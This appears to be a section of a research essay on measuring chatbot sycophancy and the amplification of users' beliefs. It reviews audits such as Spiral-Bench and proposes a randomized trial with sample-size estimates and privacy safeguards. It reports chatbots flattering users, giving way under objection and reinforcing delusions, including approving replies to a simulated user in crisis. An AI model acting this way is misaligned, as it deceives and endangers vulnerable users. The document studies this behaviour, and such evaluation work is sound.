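Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted sycophancy directly in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users objected to something Claude had said and 9% when they did not. GPT-4o had also given way to users in Jiang and colleagues' debates.

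Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and proposes follow-up interviews. Interviews could establish what people did next, but they would be less useful for measuring Claude's influence, because people would have to guess what they would have thought without it.

### Audits with simulated users

Outside researchers usually can't see users' conversations with chatbots, so many use one language model to simulate the user and another to respond. In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, Kimi K2 simulates a trusting, easily influenced person in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then grades the tested chatbot for behaviours such as pushing back, flattering the user and reinforcing delusions. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored more than 86 points in an early round, while DeepSeek-R1-0528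 scored 22.4.

Most such tests reach the model through an API, a connection that software developers use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results also apply to the website that ordinary people use. They ran each of 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both through the API and on the website, making 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

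The API and the website gave different results, although OpenAI offers these API versions for evaluating the models behind the website. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more on the website. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5, which fits OpenAI's claim to have reduced sycophancy. But ChatGPT-5 still flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn.

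Audit results can also become outdated within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, it showed about ten times as much helpful as harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o's results had barely changed, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to be the main reason. The reversal may well reflect the large improvements over the August version of GPT-5 that OpenAI reported at around this time.

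The study is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. The simulated user also did things that a person would not. In one conversation it kept typing while it said it was calling a crisis line, then in an ambulance, then at the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded approvingly throughout.

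*DelusionEval* (2026) reviews earlier tests for delusion-related behaviour, including these two, and finds that none uses data from real conversations between people and chatbots. Researchers often lack access to such data. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studies whether chatbots amplify delusional language, using simulated users built from people's Reddit posts because the same people's chatbot conversations were unavailable.

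Simulated users can still be adequate for measuring how a chatbot behaves. *FIGS* (2026) tested three chatbots with three different models playing the user, and each chatbot's sycophancy rate hardly changed from one simulated user to another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate, for example, stayed between 38% and 42%. On a second measure, however, failure rates rose steeply when a more capable model played the user, so researchers have to check each measure separately.

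Measuring influence on the user is harder, because a simulated user has no settled beliefs for the chatbot to change. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) add in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing one part of a simulated experiment can also change who is being simulated. If the chatbot objects bluntly, the model playing the user may continue as the kind of person who tends to provoke blunt objections. The two versions of the chatbot would then be talking to different kinds of people, despite random assignment. A company can use simulated users to check whether a new version is more sycophantic, but not to measure amplification.

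### Belief switch and belief shift

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) develops two measures for real people. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI-written reply and rated the same statement again. The slider ran from −50 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to +50 (certainly true, or complete agreement), and participants could not choose zero, so everyone took a side. The first rating is x₁, the second is x₂, and a is +1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it.

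Belief switch is 1 if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, meaning that the person changed sides, and 0 otherwise. Belief shift is

a(x₂ − x₁),

which is positive when the person moved towards the AI's position. Amplification uses the person's own initial side, s, in place of a. Three invented cases show the difference.

| Before | AI's position | After | Belief switch | Belief shift | Movement towards own side |
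|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | For | +28 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| +20 | Against | +12 | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| −20 | For | +5 | 1 | +25 | −25 |

The belief shift is positive in all three cases, but only the first person moved further towards their own side. A high average belief shift therefore shows that the AI was persuasive, not that it amplified people's views. Counting the people who switched sides would not detect amplification either, because people whose views harden stay on the same side.

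In the experiment, people strengthened their view after the AI agreed with them in 28.7% of cases. They switched to the AI's side in 21.0%, weakened their view without switching sides in 9.0%, and kept the same view in 22.1%. In the remaining 19.3%, they moved away from the AI's position. Some of them had misread which side the AI took, and the figure falls to 12.2% when measured against the side they thought it took.

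Every participant read a reply each time, so Wu and colleagues had no control group, and their data cannot measure amplification.

### A design for deployed chatbots

A company could measure amplification by adding surveys and a longer follow-up to the A/B tests it already runs.

1. Before the test, participants say where they stand on several questions and how certain they are. They also answer questions about traits that might matter, such as loneliness and proneness to suspicion. Asking twice, a week or two apart, makes these answers more reliable.
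2. The company randomly assigns each participant one of two versions that differ in how readily they agree with users. Both should be versions it would be willing to release, so that nobody receives a chatbot that the company believes to be harmful.
3. Researchers repeat the survey after three and six months. They include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since a less agreeable version may lose more users.
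4. Software labels the conversations, for instance by how often a survey topic came up and how often the chatbot agreed. Researchers receive these labels without the text.
5. The researchers estimate the effect on each side of every question. They report the average and also how many people moved very far.

The result would show how much amplification the more agreeable version causes compared with the less agreeable one. Estimating the effect of having a chatbot at all requires a third group without one, such as people who agree to wait several months before using one.

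Because users choose their own topics, researchers should group people by what they discussed before the test, not during it, much as Velez and colleagues did. With dated labels, they could also apply the decaying-influence model from the study of delusional users' logs, this time to randomly assigned versions.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is a sensible target, since eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

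With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Therefore

0.03 = 2.80 × √(2/n), and n = 2 × (2.80/0.03)² ≈ 17,400.

Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey reduces this number, because those answers predict much of the variation in their later ones. If the two sets of answers correlate at r, the adjustment multiplies n by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, n falls from 17,400 to 17,400 × 0.36, or about 6,300.

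An uneven split of opinion further increases the required sample size, n, because measuring amplification requires an estimate for each side, and the estimate for the smaller side is less precise. If a share p of participants holds one view, n grows by a factor of 1/(4p(1 − p)), which is about 1.56 for an 80–20 split.

| Conditions | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 17,400 |
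| Earlier answers correlate at 0.5 with later ones | 13,100 |
| Earlier answers correlate at 0.8 | 6,300 |
| Correlation of 0.8, opinion split 80 to 20 | 9,800 |
| The same, and a third of participants drop out | 14,700 |

Two groups of 14,700 would be very large for a university study but make up less than 0.004% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Researchers would need far fewer people if they recruited only those who already discuss the topic. An average effect of 0.03 might reflect an effect of 0.3 on one user in ten and none on the rest. A trial of those users alone would need only about 170 people per group to detect that effect, even without adjusting for earlier answers. The result would apply only to such users.

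### Severe harm behind an average of zero

Suppose a more agreeable version moves one user in a thousand 3 standard deviations further into a delusional belief and moves everyone else 0.003 standard deviations the other way. The average effect is

0.001 × 3 − 0.999 × 0.003 ≈ 0.

However large the trial, its average would show practically nothing. Yet among 800 million users, 800,000 people would have come to serious harm.

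Even if the other users were unaffected, the average effect would be only 0.003 standard deviations. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, or about 630,000 per group with a correlation of 0.8. It is much more efficient to count severe cases. If a proportion p₁ of users reaches a severe score with one version and p₂ with the other, the number needed per group is

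n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. For rates of 1 and 2 in a thousand, this gives about 23,500. A trial with 6,300 people per group, large enough for the average, would expect about 6 severe cases in one group and 13 in the other. It would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers should decide which scores count as severe before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose the threshold that gives the most striking difference. They should also count large improvements, since a version that harms one user in a thousand may greatly help another.

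Missing survey responses are a particular problem here because someone who is in hospital or deeply suspicious of strangers is unlikely to respond. Losing six such people from a group of 6,300 would hardly change the average but could remove every severe case. Labels from their earlier conversations would at least show whether the people who didn't respond had been in distress.

### Consent, privacy and access to the data

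A trial that links people's politics and mental health to their conversations needs their explicit consent. Telling participants beforehand that the study is about flattery might make them watch for it, so the researchers could say only that each person will receive one of two versions, and explain the difference at the end. People who agree to take part will differ from those who refuse, perhaps by being less suspicious, so the trial may miss some of the most vulnerable users. Participants in crisis may also be unable to give meaningful consent. An independent board should therefore be able to see interim results and stop the trial, and the researchers need to decide in advance who will help if the labels suggest that a participant is in danger.

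Anthropic's studies show that a company can analyse conversations without staff reading them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio, software that sorts conversations into groups and summarises each group. They state that nobody viewed user data without permission. This protection also prevented them from following people from one conversation to the next. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so researchers running a trial lasting months would have to label conversations as they happen and store only the labels.

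The data could be split so that the company holds the conversations, an outside institution holds the survey answers, and a random code connects the two. The institution would receive weekly labels but no text, and the company would never learn an individual participant's politics or mental health. This protects ordinary participants better than those who suffer severe harm, because a label such as "believes the chatbot is a deity", combined with an age and a region, could identify someone. Publishing only totals for larger groups reduces this risk but hides some of the detail about the cases that matter most. A few approved researchers could instead examine those cases on a secure system from which they cannot copy data.

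Companies have a commercial interest in the result, so it also matters who controls the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent evaluators have to accept the companies' published figures without being able to check them. In a joint trial, outside researchers could register their analysis in advance, check a sample of the labels with participants' permission and publish whatever they find. The company would also have to tell them about every change to the model during the trial. Anthropic has published the instructions its classifiers used, so other companies could apply the same definitions to their own chatbots. Outsiders can use these instructions too, but only on conversations that users choose to share.
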